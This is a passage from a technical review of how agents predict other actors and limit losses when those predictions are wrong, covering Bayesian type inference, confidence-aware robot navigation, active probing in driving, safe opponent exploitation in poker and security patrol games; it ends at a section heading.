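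An agent can predict another actor's behaviour correctly without ever learning the actor's type. In one example, a partner cooperates as long as the agent does. After a betrayal, one type of partner turns permanently hostile with probability 0.1, and the other with probability 0.5. If the two types are equally likely at the start and the partner turns hostile after the first betrayal, the probability that it is the second type rises to 83%. It stays there because both types behave identically from then on.

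Actors who change type cause more trouble. Suppose the agent considers two types, one that always chooses A and one that always chooses B, but its partner switches between them at random. Once the agent has seen both actions, it has ruled out both types, and updating by Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. A milder version can happen on the road. If a driver slows during five half-second intervals and then decides not to yield, a car that started with a 50% probability of yielding needs nine intervals without slowing before it rates not yielding as more likely.

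Albrecht and colleagues also consider adding the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them, which lets the agent learn how often a partner is of each type. But this can fail when the partner never changes. If one type always chooses A and another chooses A half the time, the agent will give a partner who always chooses A only a 2/3 probability of being the first type, however long it watches. Fisac and colleagues keep the multiplication, but between observations they move the probabilities slightly towards equality, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. Setting a lower limit on the probabilities has a similar effect. If the car never lets the chance of a non-yielding driver fall below 1%, it notices the change of mind after 2.5 seconds instead of 4.5. Albrecht and Stone list changing behaviour among the open problems in modelling other agents.

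### Beliefs about whole policies

A list of two or three types leaves out most of the ways people can behave. Laidlaw and Dragan start from a probability distribution over all possible policies, which they call the Boltzmann policy distribution. They contrast it with the usual noisy-rational model, which assigns a probability to each sequence τ of situations s and actions a:

p(τ) ∝ exp(β Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ))

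Here R is the reward for an action, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The exponential of a sum is a product, so when the model predicts the next action, the factors for earlier steps cancel. What remains is a single fixed policy π*:

p(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) = π*(aₜ | sₜ)

Given the present situation, past actions therefore tell this model nothing about future ones. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign a probability to each policy π according to its expected total reward J(π):

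p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

To predict an action, they average over the policies, giving more weight to those that fit what the person has done so far:

p(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) = ∫ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(π | s₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) dπ

Their example is a commuter who has taken route A for four days although route B is shorter. Suppose B gives 1 more unit of reward per day and β is 2. The noisy-rational model gives route A a 12% chance every day, including the fifth. Now suppose instead that the commuter follows one of three policies: always A, always B, or a coin toss each morning. Their expected rewards per day are 0, 1 and 0.5, so their starting probabilities are 9%, 67% and 24%. Four days of route A rule out "always B" and reduce the weight of the coin toss by a factor of 16. "Always A" then has a probability of 85%, and the predicted chance of route A on the fifth day is 93%.

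The real distribution covers too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan approximated it with a neural network that takes the situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers, where each list produces a different policy. Training favours policies that score well and differ from one another. They then drew 50,000 policies, simulated one game with each, and trained another network to predict a player's next action from everything that player had done so far. The method requires knowing what people are trying to achieve, but it doesn't require recordings of them.

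Laidlaw and Dragan tested their method's predictions on recordings of real people in three *Overcooked* kitchens. Within a single game of about three minutes, the method predicted people nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games in the same kitchen, while the noisy-rational model did no better than chance. Part of that gap arose because players stood still on most turns. When the researchers left those turns out, the noisy-rational model improved but was still the worst of the three, and the new method picked the right action slightly less often than the imitation model.

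In the collaboration tests, each agent trained with one kind of human model and then worked with a proxy human cloned from separate recordings. The agent trained with the policy distribution consistently outscored the one trained with the noisy-rational model, and scored close to the one trained with a clone.

Letting the agent remember its partner's earlier actions made surprisingly little difference. An agent without memory has little chance of recognising who it is playing with, so most of the improvement probably came from practising with more realistic partners. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder to train. The test may also understate the benefit of memory, because a clone trained on many people's pooled games has weaker personal habits than any one of those people.

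### When no type on the list is right

Bayes' rule compares the types on the list only with one another. Suppose a driver slows in half of the half-second intervals, which matches neither the 0.7 probability of slowing for a yielding driver nor the 0.1 for a non-yielding one. After ten intervals, five of them with slowing, a car that started at 50% assigns a 99% probability to the driver being a yielding one. That probability keeps rising if the pattern continues.

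Fisac and colleagues deal with this by giving β a new meaning. They treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, not as a measure of how reliably the person chooses. If someone does things the model considers unlikely, they may be perfectly rational and have a reason that the model lacks. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule:

new b(β) ∝ P(action | situation, β) × old b(β)

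Suppose a person can step in any of eight directions, and a step straight towards their destination is worth 1 more than any other. The robot considers only two values of β, 5 and 0, and starts out 90% sure of 5. Then the person steps sideways twice:

| Sideways steps so far | Chance that β is 5 | Predicted chance that the next step is straight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 87% |
| 1 | 32% | 39% |
| 2 | 2% | 14% |

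After two surprises, the forecast is spread almost evenly over the eight directions, and the robot leaves more room. If the person returns to the direct route, each straight step multiplies the odds of the higher β by nearly eight, so confidence recovers quickly.

To test this, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to cross the same space. They compared their method, which adapts β, with a drone that always used a β of 10 (high confidence) and one that always used 0.05 (low confidence). When people walked straight to a destination the drone knew, all three performed about equally well. When people had to step around spilled coffee the drone did not know about, the adaptive drone nearly always kept a safe distance. The other two came closer to the person and took longer to reach their goal. In the third set-up,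 people visited two known destinations and then one the model did not include. All three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

The recorded people could not react to the drone, and it had to avoid only one of them at a time. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the safety calculation is also somewhat optimistic, because it uses the highest collision risk at any single moment as the risk of the whole path. The method relies on frequent replanning to correct the error.

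When its confidence is low, the robot can detect that its model is failing, but it has no better model to use. Anyone who can see a puddle can easily predict that a person will walk around it, but a robot that can't see it forecasts movement in every direction. Similarly, no value of β fits a driver who never yields, so the car becomes unsure about someone whose behaviour is completely regular. A list that includes "never yields" would predict this driver better, so it makes sense to use both methods. Fisac and colleagues' robot can update its beliefs about β and about a person's destination together.

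Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, made this joint update fast enough for several people. Their program simulates 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. It can update its forecast about 125 times a second for one person, and 11 times a second for five people with 21 possible destinations. But in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space, and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera showed standing still. This frees up space, but the forecast then puts almost no probability on the chance that a bystander suddenly sets off. They report some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real people.

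The same idea works with a learned predictor. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to a neural network that forecasts a human-driven car. The method uses the forecast unchanged when confidence is high, and widens the range of steering and acceleration the robot must allow for from the other car when confidence falls. Always allowing for everything physically possible would be safer, but can leave the robot without a path it can take.

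### Testing whether a hypothesis fits

An agent can also test whether its best hypothesis fits what it has observed. If the car watches the driver who slows half the time for 40 half-second intervals, and sees slowing in 20 of them, Bayes' rule makes it almost certain that the driver is yielding. But a driver who really was yielding, and so slowed with probability 0.7 in each interval, would slow in 20 or fewer less than 1% of the time. A statistical test would therefore reject the hypothesis. With five slowings in ten intervals, the figure is 15%, which is too high to reject it. Forty intervals take 20 seconds, so such a test suits a long collaboration better than a merge.

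Counting actions works here because the predicted probability never changes. In most interactions it changes with the situation, so *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes a more general test. At each step, the agent draws an imaginary action from its hypothesis and adds it to an imaginary record. It scores the real and imaginary records by how well they fit the hypothesis, and takes the difference. The agent then generates many more imaginary records to estimate how large that difference usually is when the hypothesis is true. If the real difference is unusually large, the agent rejects the hypothesis. The designer can combine several scores, since each may miss errors that another detects. In the paper's experiments, the test was accurate and took little computation.

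An agent that tests its hypothesis about another actor at every step will sometimes reject a correct hypothesis by chance. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest acting when the test keeps rejecting the hypothesis, and weighing those rejections with other evidence. The agent can then look for another hypothesis or switch to a safe default plan.

An agent may complete its task even if its hypothesis about another actor is false. For example, a self-driving car may merge safely after mistaking a driver who is slowing to park for a courteous one who always yields. Albrecht and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent with the wrong types still completes its task. Their strictest condition uses bisimulation, a relation from computer science in which two processes match step by step, with equal probabilities of moving to matching states. If the interaction the agent expects matches the real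 one in this way, the agent still achieves a form of optimal performance. A designer can check this before deployment, but only against true types that the designer has thought of, whereas the statistical test doesn't require a list of true types.

### Acting to find out

Some types of actor behave the same way until the agent does something that they respond to differently. For example, two drivers may both hold their speed while an autonomous car waits at the side of the road, although only one of them would let it in. If the car edged forward, their reactions could show which one. Sadigh and colleagues proposed such actions in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), and *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) applies the idea to groups.

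Suppose that by edging forward, a self-driving car raises the chance that a yielding driver slows in the next half second from 0.7 to 0.95, while a non-yielding driver's chance stays at 0.1. Failing to slow is then 18 times as likely from a non-yielding driver as from a yielding one, compared with three times if the car had only watched. If the driver doesn't slow, a 5% estimate that they are non-yielding rises to 49%, rather than 14%.

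An agent can choose among possible probes by calculating how much uncertainty each would leave on average. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ b log₂ b, where b is the probability of each type. Two equally likely types have an entropy of 1 bit. In the example, watching for half a second would reduce this to an average of 0.70 bits, and edging forward for half a second would reduce it to 0.38.

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) simulates a lane merge in which the car assigns probabilities to the other driver being aggressive, neutral or cooperative. It then picks the manoeuvre that should leave the least entropy, or uncertainty, about the driver's type. In its example, the car's estimate shifts from "aggressive" to "neutral" and finally to "cooperative" as the driver adjusts their speed and yields. But the manoeuvre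 also puts pressure on the driver to yield. A driver who gives way because a car is pushing in may not do so next time, so the car should be careful about recording "cooperative" as a lasting trait.

Reducing uncertainty about another actor is useful only if it could change what the agent does. Albrecht and colleagues study a planner that accounts for this. It values each action partly by how the other actor's response would change the planner's beliefs and later choices, so it probes only when the response is expected to improve its results. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in practice the planner looks only a few steps ahead and can miss probes whose benefits come later. It also values a probe only for telling apart the types of actor already on its list, and gives no value to discovering a new type.

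Testing whether a human driver will yield is dangerous if the driver does not respond. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) studied this risk in simulated driving. In three scenarios, the robot car started slowly or at a safe distance. It began to change lanes or speed up to see whether the human would yield, and saved time with almost no near-misses. In three others, it started close to the human's car and at high speed. In these scenarios, a robot car trained to judge when testing was safe chose to wait, and one that tested the human freely had significantly more near-misses.

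*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found that probing beat passive learning in simulation, but it assumed the human's way of driving stays fixed. Real drivers may take offence at a car that keeps edging forward to test them, or learn to ignore it. An actor who wants to hide their type can also respond misleadingly.

### Whether better beliefs improve teamwork

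In teamwork, a partner's abilities can matter more than their preferences. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe a person by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether they can carry plates or use a knife. The same list can be used across tasks. After each task, the agent samples 500 possible lists and works out how the team would have done the task under each. It keeps the lists whose results resemble what happened and takes the majority answer among them for each capability.

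In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the agent's estimates of what its partner could do were almost perfect after five tasks. The share of the agent's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 5% for a partner with few capabilities, and to below 30% for one with many. In a version of *Overcooked* with ten capabilities, the agent still misjudged about a fifth of them after five tasks. It gave the partner far fewer impossible jobs, but the share of actions that needed correcting hardly changed for two of the three kinds of partner. There are many equally good ways to divide the work in a kitchen, and an agent that knows what its partner can do still may not know which one the partner will choose.

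Tisnikar and colleagues then applied the method to 225 recorded games by 15 people. It often failed to update at all, because people rarely did what the planner considered best. A revised version compares each list of capabilities with up to 50 ways of doing the task, and keeps the list if any of them resembles the person's behaviour. For the three kinds of restriction, this cut the share of wrong capabilities from 49% to 29%, from 75% to 39%, and from 46% to 27%. However, the first and third restrictions each appear to remove three of the ten capabilities, so an agent that assumed everyone could do everything would get 30% of them wrong, which is hardly worse than the revised method's 29% and 27%.

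Agents that use a language model to plan may also fail to change their plans after recognising what a partner is doing. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for a cooking game that keeps a probability for each job its partner might be doing, such as chopping or washing up, and updates these after every visible action. If the partner does something very unlikely under the agent's best guess about the partner's job, the agent drops its own job and asks the language model for a new plan. It checks for unlikely actions before updating the probabilities, because the update may change its best guess to one that explains the action. It ignores unlikely actions when its guess was unstable or uncertain, or when it has only just replanned.

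Goel and colleagues compared it with ProAgent, an earlier language agent without the Bayesian update. The last two columns show how often each agent guessed its partner's job correctly but still did a job that didn't fit with it:

| Kitchen | Correct guesses, new agent | Correct guesses, ProAgent | Poor choice despite correct guess, new agent | Poor choice despite correct guess, ProAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
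| Open | 79% | 78% | 20% | 41% |
| Ring | 71% | 71% | 28% | 38% |
| Neither cook can serve alone | 61% | 60% | 42% | 47% |

The two agents had equally accurate beliefs about their partners, so accurate beliefs alone did not produce good coordination. Goel and colleagues also tested their agent with parts removed. In the open kitchen, with partners who preferred plating and washing up, it scored 1,080 with no beliefs, 1,190 when the language model only read the beliefs in its instructions, 1,405 when the beliefs only triggered interruptions, and 1,533 with both. Scores varied by more than 400 points from game to game, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In the ring kitchen, with partners who preferred fetching ingredients, the agent without beliefs did best, scoring 607 points against 506 for the full version.

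Goel and colleagues also tested three simpler rules for when to replan. In the open kitchen with the first group of partners, all three scored about as well as their agent but made many more plans. Their agent made two new plans per game, compared with 43 when replanning every ten steps, 119 when a second language model decided, and 169 when replanning whenever the partner finished a job or held a relevant item. Better timing mainly saved computation. Planning remained the weak point. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o made little consistent difference, and agents trained by reinforcement learning scored higher in most settings.

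All the partners were simulated. The agent infers a partner's job by comparing their movements with how it would move if it were doing each job, so it could mistake a person who takes an odd route to the sink for one who has changed jobs.

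## Limiting the loss when the model is wrong

An agent that keeps correcting its model of humans will still sometimes act on a wrong one, so its designer also has to limit the loss from wrong predictions. Most research on this is about two-player zero-sum games such as poker.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1, and the average opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every time, which scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round on average. But against someone who always plays scissors, it loses 1 point a round.

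An accurate average can hide such people, as with the cars and buses. The average would be the same if half of all players always chose rock, a quarter always chose paper and a quarter always chose scissors, but the agent would then lose every round to one person in four.

Playing each option a third of the time is safe because it earns 0 on average against anybody. An agent can compromise by playing paper with probability w and the safe mix otherwise. It then earns 0.25w on average against the average opponent and loses w to one who always plays scissors. This possible loss is the policy's exploitability, which is how much more it loses than the safest policy when each faces the opponent best able to beat it.

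| Weight on paper (w) | Gain against the average opponent | Exploitability | Highest gain any policy can reach at that exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The last column shows that the simple compromise earns less than it could for the risk it takes. An agent that plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, and never plays scissors, can lose at most 0.33 a round. It earns 0.167, twice as much as the compromise with the same exploitability. The agent gives up scissors first because it is the worst choice against this model, but keeps rock to protect against an opponent who plays scissors.

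### Restricted Nash response

In poker, nobody can find the best policy for a given risk by hand. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a way to compute it. Their example is a new version of a familiar poker program that probably plays 75% of hands as before and the other 25% in some unknown way. The agent solves a modified game in which a hidden draw makes the opponent follow the model with probability p and otherwise leaves it free to do its worst. The agent's side of the equilibrium is the restricted Nash response. It maximises

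p × (gain against the model) − (1 − p) × (exploitability)

When p is 0, this gives the safest policy, and when p is 1, it gives a plain best response. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the policy is the safe mix when p is below 2/3, one third rock and two thirds paper when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when p is above 8/9.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy that is as exploitable as the restricted response, or less so, earns more against the model. Such a policy would raise the first term of the formula without raising the penalty, so the restricted response would not have maximized the formula.

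They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, against seven existing programs. For each program they built a model, typically from 5 million observed hands, and computed both a plain best response and a restricted response with an exploitability of about 100. The units are thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. Each response then played all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program:

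| Program modelled | Best response: gain against it | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: gain against it | Restricted response: average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
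| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

The best response to A60, a weak player, wins a great deal from it but loses an average of 472 to the other seven programs. The restricted response wins 582 from A60 and an average of about 7 from the others, while the near-equilibrium program wins 93 from A60 and an average of 51 from the others. The best choice therefore depends on how often the agent will meet A60. If the other programs are equally common, the near-equilibrium program wins the most when A60 makes up less than 8% of opponents, the restricted response when it makes up 8% to 23%, and the best response above that.

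The seven restricted responses average 56 in the last column, the same as the near-equilibrium program. An agent that picked one at random would gain nothing from having models, so it has to find out which one suits its opponent. Johanson and colleagues built a player that chose among four responses based on its results during a 1,000-hand match. Against two programs that none of the responses had been designed for, the player won more than the near-equilibrium program did when it used restricted responses, but it did badly when it used plain best responses.

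The exploitability of 100 applies to a simplified version of the game, in which similar hands count as the same and there are about 6 billion states. It may differ in the full game, which has about 10¹⁸ states.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response limits the expected loss per round, but the total can keep growing. A policy with an exploitability of 0.33 can lose 33 points in 100 rounds. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, limit the total instead, by letting the agent risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it. The agent keeps a running balance k, which starts at zero. In each round it may use any policy x whose exploitability is at most k, and after the opponent's action b it updates the balance:

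new k = k + u(x, b) − v

Here u(x, b) is the agent's expected payoff and v is the value of the game, the average payoff that safe play guarantees. The agent never risks more than k, so the balance never falls below zero, and the agent's total expected payoff is at least what safe play guarantees.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors can also skip a round, in which case they lose 1 point and the agent gains 1. Until the opponent skips, the agent has to play the safe mix. After one skip, the agent's balance is 1, so it can risk playing paper. If the opponent plays scissors, the balance returns to 0 and the agent goes back to the safe mix. If the opponent plays rock, the balance rises to 2.

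Without the option to skip, the agent could never start exploiting its opponent safely. Every choice earns 0 against the safe mix, so an opponent who overplays rock loses nothing. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines a gift as a policy that is not a best response to some equilibrium policy of the agent. Safe exploitation requires such gifts, a two-player zero-sum game and an exact equilibrium. The guarantee doesn't ensure a profit, and it covers expected payoffs, so the agent can still lose through bad luck.

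An earlier method by McCracken and Bowling does not need gifts. It uses a small allowance that shrinks over time, such as 1/t in round t. Over 1,000 rounds this adds up to about 7.5 points, or less than 0.01 a round. Jeary and Turrini object that the method is provably safe only if the game goes on forever.

The method in *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) limits the total loss to a constant. The agent starts by playing the safe policy nearly all the time, with a small weight on a learning algorithm. Whenever the agent's results suggest that the safe policy is doing much worse than some alternative, it doubles that weight and restarts the learner. In rock-paper-scissors, its total expected loss is at most 2 points over any number of rounds. If the opponent can be exploited and does not react to the agent, the agent's winnings eventually grow in proportion to the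 number of rounds.

The proof applies to symmetric zero-sum games in which the safe policy uses every action. If the safe policy leaves some actions out, the agent stays safe but can exploit the opponent only with the others. The winnings can also take a long time to appear, because they may fall short of the best fixed policy's by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T. If the shortfall were 10√T, the guaranteed winnings against the average opponent in the example would be 0.25T − 10√T, which is negative until round 1,600.

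### Larger games and inaccurate models

Exact equilibria can't be computed in large games. Even two-player poker has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points when there is no betting limit, so programs solve a simplified version to get an approximate equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety from the worst result of the agent's existing policy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires only that adapting to an opponent doesn't make the agent more exploitable than before. Both standards are easier to meet than one based on an exact equilibrium, but they protect the agent only as well as its starting policy does. Earlier programs that looked a limited number of moves ahead also couldn't include what they knew about the opponent, a problem that *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) addresses.

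The agent in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) checks each policy before playing it. It counts the opponent's actions and treats a habit as real only when the evidence places it clearly outside equilibrium play. It then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the evidence, computes restricted responses for several values of p, and works out how much each could lose to a perfect opponent. It rejects any policy whose possible loss exceeds a set limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't raise the possible loss above that limit.

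Li and Huang tested this against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand:

| Method | Average gain per hand, late in the match | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mix of best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with the budget check | 0.209 | 0.150 |

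All three methods estimated the opponent in the same way. The simple mix earned slightly more than the others but could lose over 13 times the budget. As in rock-paper-scissors, the gain was not worth the extra risk. Fixing p at 0.5 happened to stay within the budget here, but a p of 0.7 went over budget in a smaller test.

The limit also holds against an opponent who knows the agent's policy. Li and Huang tested this with an opponent that computed a best response before every hand, and the agent's worst expected loss was 0.063 chips. The same agent without a budget lost 1.79 chips per hand on average. However, the budget applies to each hand, so the agent could still have an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands without exceeding it. The check also requires calculating the worst case exactly, which is feasible only in small games.

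Other work tries to make the agent less sensitive to errors in its model but does not limit the loss. *Uncertainty-Aware Opponent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines a network that predicts one course of action with another that predicts a range of them. The agent did better than earlier methods in cooperative, competitive and mixed games, including games with people. Its advantage was clearest when the other player behaved very randomly.

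### Partners and other non-enemies

In a zero-sum game, the worst possible opponent is one who plays very well. In other games, the worst possible actor may have to harm themselves to harm the agent. A car that prepares for a driver who wants to crash will never pull out. An agent in the cooking game that prepares for a partner who blocks the only passage has no reason to prefer one plan to another. Even zero-sum games cause difficulties when they have more than two players. Jeary and Turrini note that it is still an open question which policy should count as optimal in them.

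Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, extend the tradeoff between gain and risk to games where the players' interests partly overlap. The designer sets how far the agent trusts its prediction and how much worst-case loss it may accept. This helps when the agent has an option whose outcome is tolerable whatever the other player does, but a team task may have no such option.

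An agent can instead prepare for the worst actor it might plausibly face. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an agent that keeps a set of policies likely to contain the opponent's real one. According to Albrecht and Stone, the set contains every policy within a certain distance of the observed frequencies, and the agent responds to the worst of them. If an opponent has played rock 50 times in 100 rounds, and paper and scissors 25 times each, the agent can be about 95% confident that paper earns at least 0.11 a round on average, provided the opponent keeps playing the same way. Engineers make a similar assumption when they set bounds on what other drivers can reasonably do.

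### Four criteria compared

Suppose a robot has to move furniture with a stranger. The payoffs below are illustrative:

| Plan | Usual partner (80%) | Slow partner (15%) | Partner who works in the opposite order (5%) | Saboteur (not expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the work | 10 | 4 | −10 | −15 |
| Follow the person's lead | 7 | 6 | 1 | −15 |
| Work alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

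If the robot prepares for every conceivable partner, the saboteur decides the matter and the robot does nothing. Without the saboteur, the answer depends on the criterion:

| Plan | Average payoff | Payoff with the worst type | Average of the worst 10% of cases | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the work | **8.1** | −10 | −3 | 13 |
| Follow the person's lead | 6.55 | 1 | **3.5** | **3** |
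| Work alone | 3 | **3** | 3 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Financial analysts call the average of the worst 10% of cases expected shortfall, a measure of tail risk. A designer can maximise it directly or add it to the ordinary average as a penalty. Averaging the worst 100% of cases gives the ordinary average, and averaging only the worst 5% gives the payoff with the worst type. This measure depends heavily on how common the rare types are, which is usually the figure with the least data. If more than 6% of partners worked in the opposite order, working alone would score highest.

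A plan's regret is how much less it earns than the best plan for the same type of partner. If the robot divides the work with someone who works in the opposite order, it gets −10 instead of the 3 it would have earned alone, so its regret is 13. Choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret takes account of missed gains as well as losses, and doesn't require knowing how common each type is. But the list of types still has to be sensible, since adding the saboteur would change the choice to working alone. The rule can also select a plan that risks serious harm for a large gain. If going ahead earns 20 with one type and −8 with another, and waiting earns nothing with either, going ahead is chosen because its maximum regret is 8, compared with 20 for waiting.

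Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, measured the regret from trusting or distrusting a model. Their simplest case is matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the agent follows its prediction with probability λ and otherwise tosses a coin, its regret is at most 1 − λ when the prediction is right and at most 1 + λ when it is wrong. They prove that no policy can improve one of these figures without worsening the other. They also apply the idea to a simulated patrol against poachers and derive limits for games that are not zero-sum. In these games, the limit on the regret from a wrong prediction is higher when the plausible types differ more from one another, so evidence that rules out an extreme type lets the agent trust its model more safely.

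A designer can first set the largest acceptable loss with any plausible actor and rule out every plan that could exceed it. A limit of −5 would rule out dividing the work. If the designer has reliable estimates of how common each type is, the robot should choose the remaining plan with the highest average result, with a tail penalty if a run of bad results would itself cause trouble. If only the list of types is reliable, the robot should minimise its largest regret across those types. Planning for the worst case over all possible behaviour is suitable when the other actor gains from the agent's losses and may know its policy, as in poker.

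### The cost of caution

One objection is that a cautious agent gives up something in nearly every encounter to avoid a loss that may never happen. Davis (2015) points out that exploitability ignores how likely the worst case is, and that it often correlates poorly with how well a poker program does against real opponents. In Johanson and colleagues' experiment, the near-equilibrium program won 93 per hand from A60, while the best response to A60 won 2,170. Li and Huang's agent earned about 18% of what it could have earned with perfect knowledge of its opponents.

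The objection is much weaker against moderate caution. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that switches from always playing paper to playing it two thirds of the time gives up a third of its gain and removes two thirds of its possible loss. Going from there to the safe mix gives up the rest of the gain and removes only the last third of the loss. Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in poker, where a small sacrifice in winnings greatly reduced exploitability. A designer can calculate this tradeoff for a particular task and stop where more safety would give up too much of the gain.

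Caution can also slow learning. Johanson and colleagues got their best models by watching each program play an opponent that called and raised at random, which led to a wide variety of situations. Building a good model took considerably more hands when the programs faced near-equilibrium players. Li and Huang's agent was also slow to recognise opponents who made many small errors. It acted against only 1 of 12 such opponents in 800-hand matches, and against 7 in 5,000-hand matches. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect player, but the agent won nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation where they made them came up too rarely.

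## Preparing for adversaries who study the model

An adversary's behaviour depends on the agent, unlike that of a bus driver who would refuse to yield whatever the oncoming car predicted. An adversary can learn what the agent expects, choose when to appear, and act like an average person until it benefits them to stop.

### Why a small share can cause most of the loss

Suppose an AI agent approves every refund request a shop receives. Approving an honest request is worth 1 to the shop in goodwill, approving a fraudulent one costs it 50, and one customer in 1,000 is a cheat. If every customer makes one request a month, the shop gains 999 − 50 = 949 a month per 1,000 customers. But a cheat who discovers that the agent approves everything may make 100 requests in a month. The shop then loses 5,000 − 999 = 4,001, although still only one customer in 1,000 is a cheat.

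The loss that adversaries cause is a product of three numbers:

share of adversaries × attacks by each × loss per attack

The type distribution gives only the share. The agent's own policy affects the other two numbers, and attackers can also choose the requests that cost the shop most. If the shop starts checking requests and the cheats give up, its records will show almost no fraud. If a designer then concluded that the risk was low and removed the checks, the cheats would come back.

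Imitation also makes the agent's beliefs misleading. Suppose the agent assumes that half of a cheat's purchases look suspicious. Ten ordinary purchases then divide the odds that a customer is a cheat by 2¹⁰, from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. If cheats always make ten ordinary purchases first, those purchases are no evidence at all, and the true chance is still 1 in 1,000. When an ordinary purchase costs the cheat 1 and the fraud earns 50, the pretence is worth keeping up for as many as 49 purchases. (Customers have already set out to manipulate AI agents that shop or run vending machines.)

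### Patrols that attackers can watch

Most experiments on predicting human attackers concern security patrols. Researchers model these as Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds after seeing it. The leader is a defender who has too few guards to cover every target and must decide how often to guard each one. The attacker watches the patrols and then picks a target.

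Suppose one guard has to protect two storerooms from a thief, with these illustrative payoffs:

| Storeroom | Thief succeeds | Thief is caught |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | Thief +5, owner −1 | Thief −5, owner +1 |
| Records | Thief +1, owner −10 | Thief −1, owner +1 |

If the guard covers a room with probability x, the thief's expected value there is

x × (payoff if caught) + (1 − x) × (payoff if successful)

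Against a perfectly rational thief, the guard should spend half the time in each room. Both rooms are then worth 0 to the thief. The usual solution assumes that the thief breaks this tie in the owner's favour by choosing the electronics, so the owner also gets 0. But if the thief chose the records, the owner would lose 4.5 on average and the thief would do no worse.

Several real systems, including one that schedules security at Los Angeles airport, were built on the assumption that attackers are perfectly rational. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested that assumption with an online game based on the airport's eight terminals. Three guards protected eight gates, and players saw each gate's chance of being guarded, the reward for getting through and the penalty for being caught. About two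 thirds of the time, players did not choose the gate with the highest expected value.

Quantal response, the noisy-rational rule applied to games, allows for such choices. Patrols based on it did significantly better than the patrol for a rational attacker in six of seven sets of payoffs, and better than a worst-case patrol in all seven. The worst-case patrol, or maximin, assumes that the attacker always picks the target that hurts the defender most. It generally had the best result against the most damaging player, but it gained nothing from most players' preference for other gates.

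Patrols that ignored unattractive gates did badly. One gate offered players a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, so two of the rival methods guarded it no more than 5% of the time. About 10% of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time one got through.

### Limiting the damage without predicting the attacker

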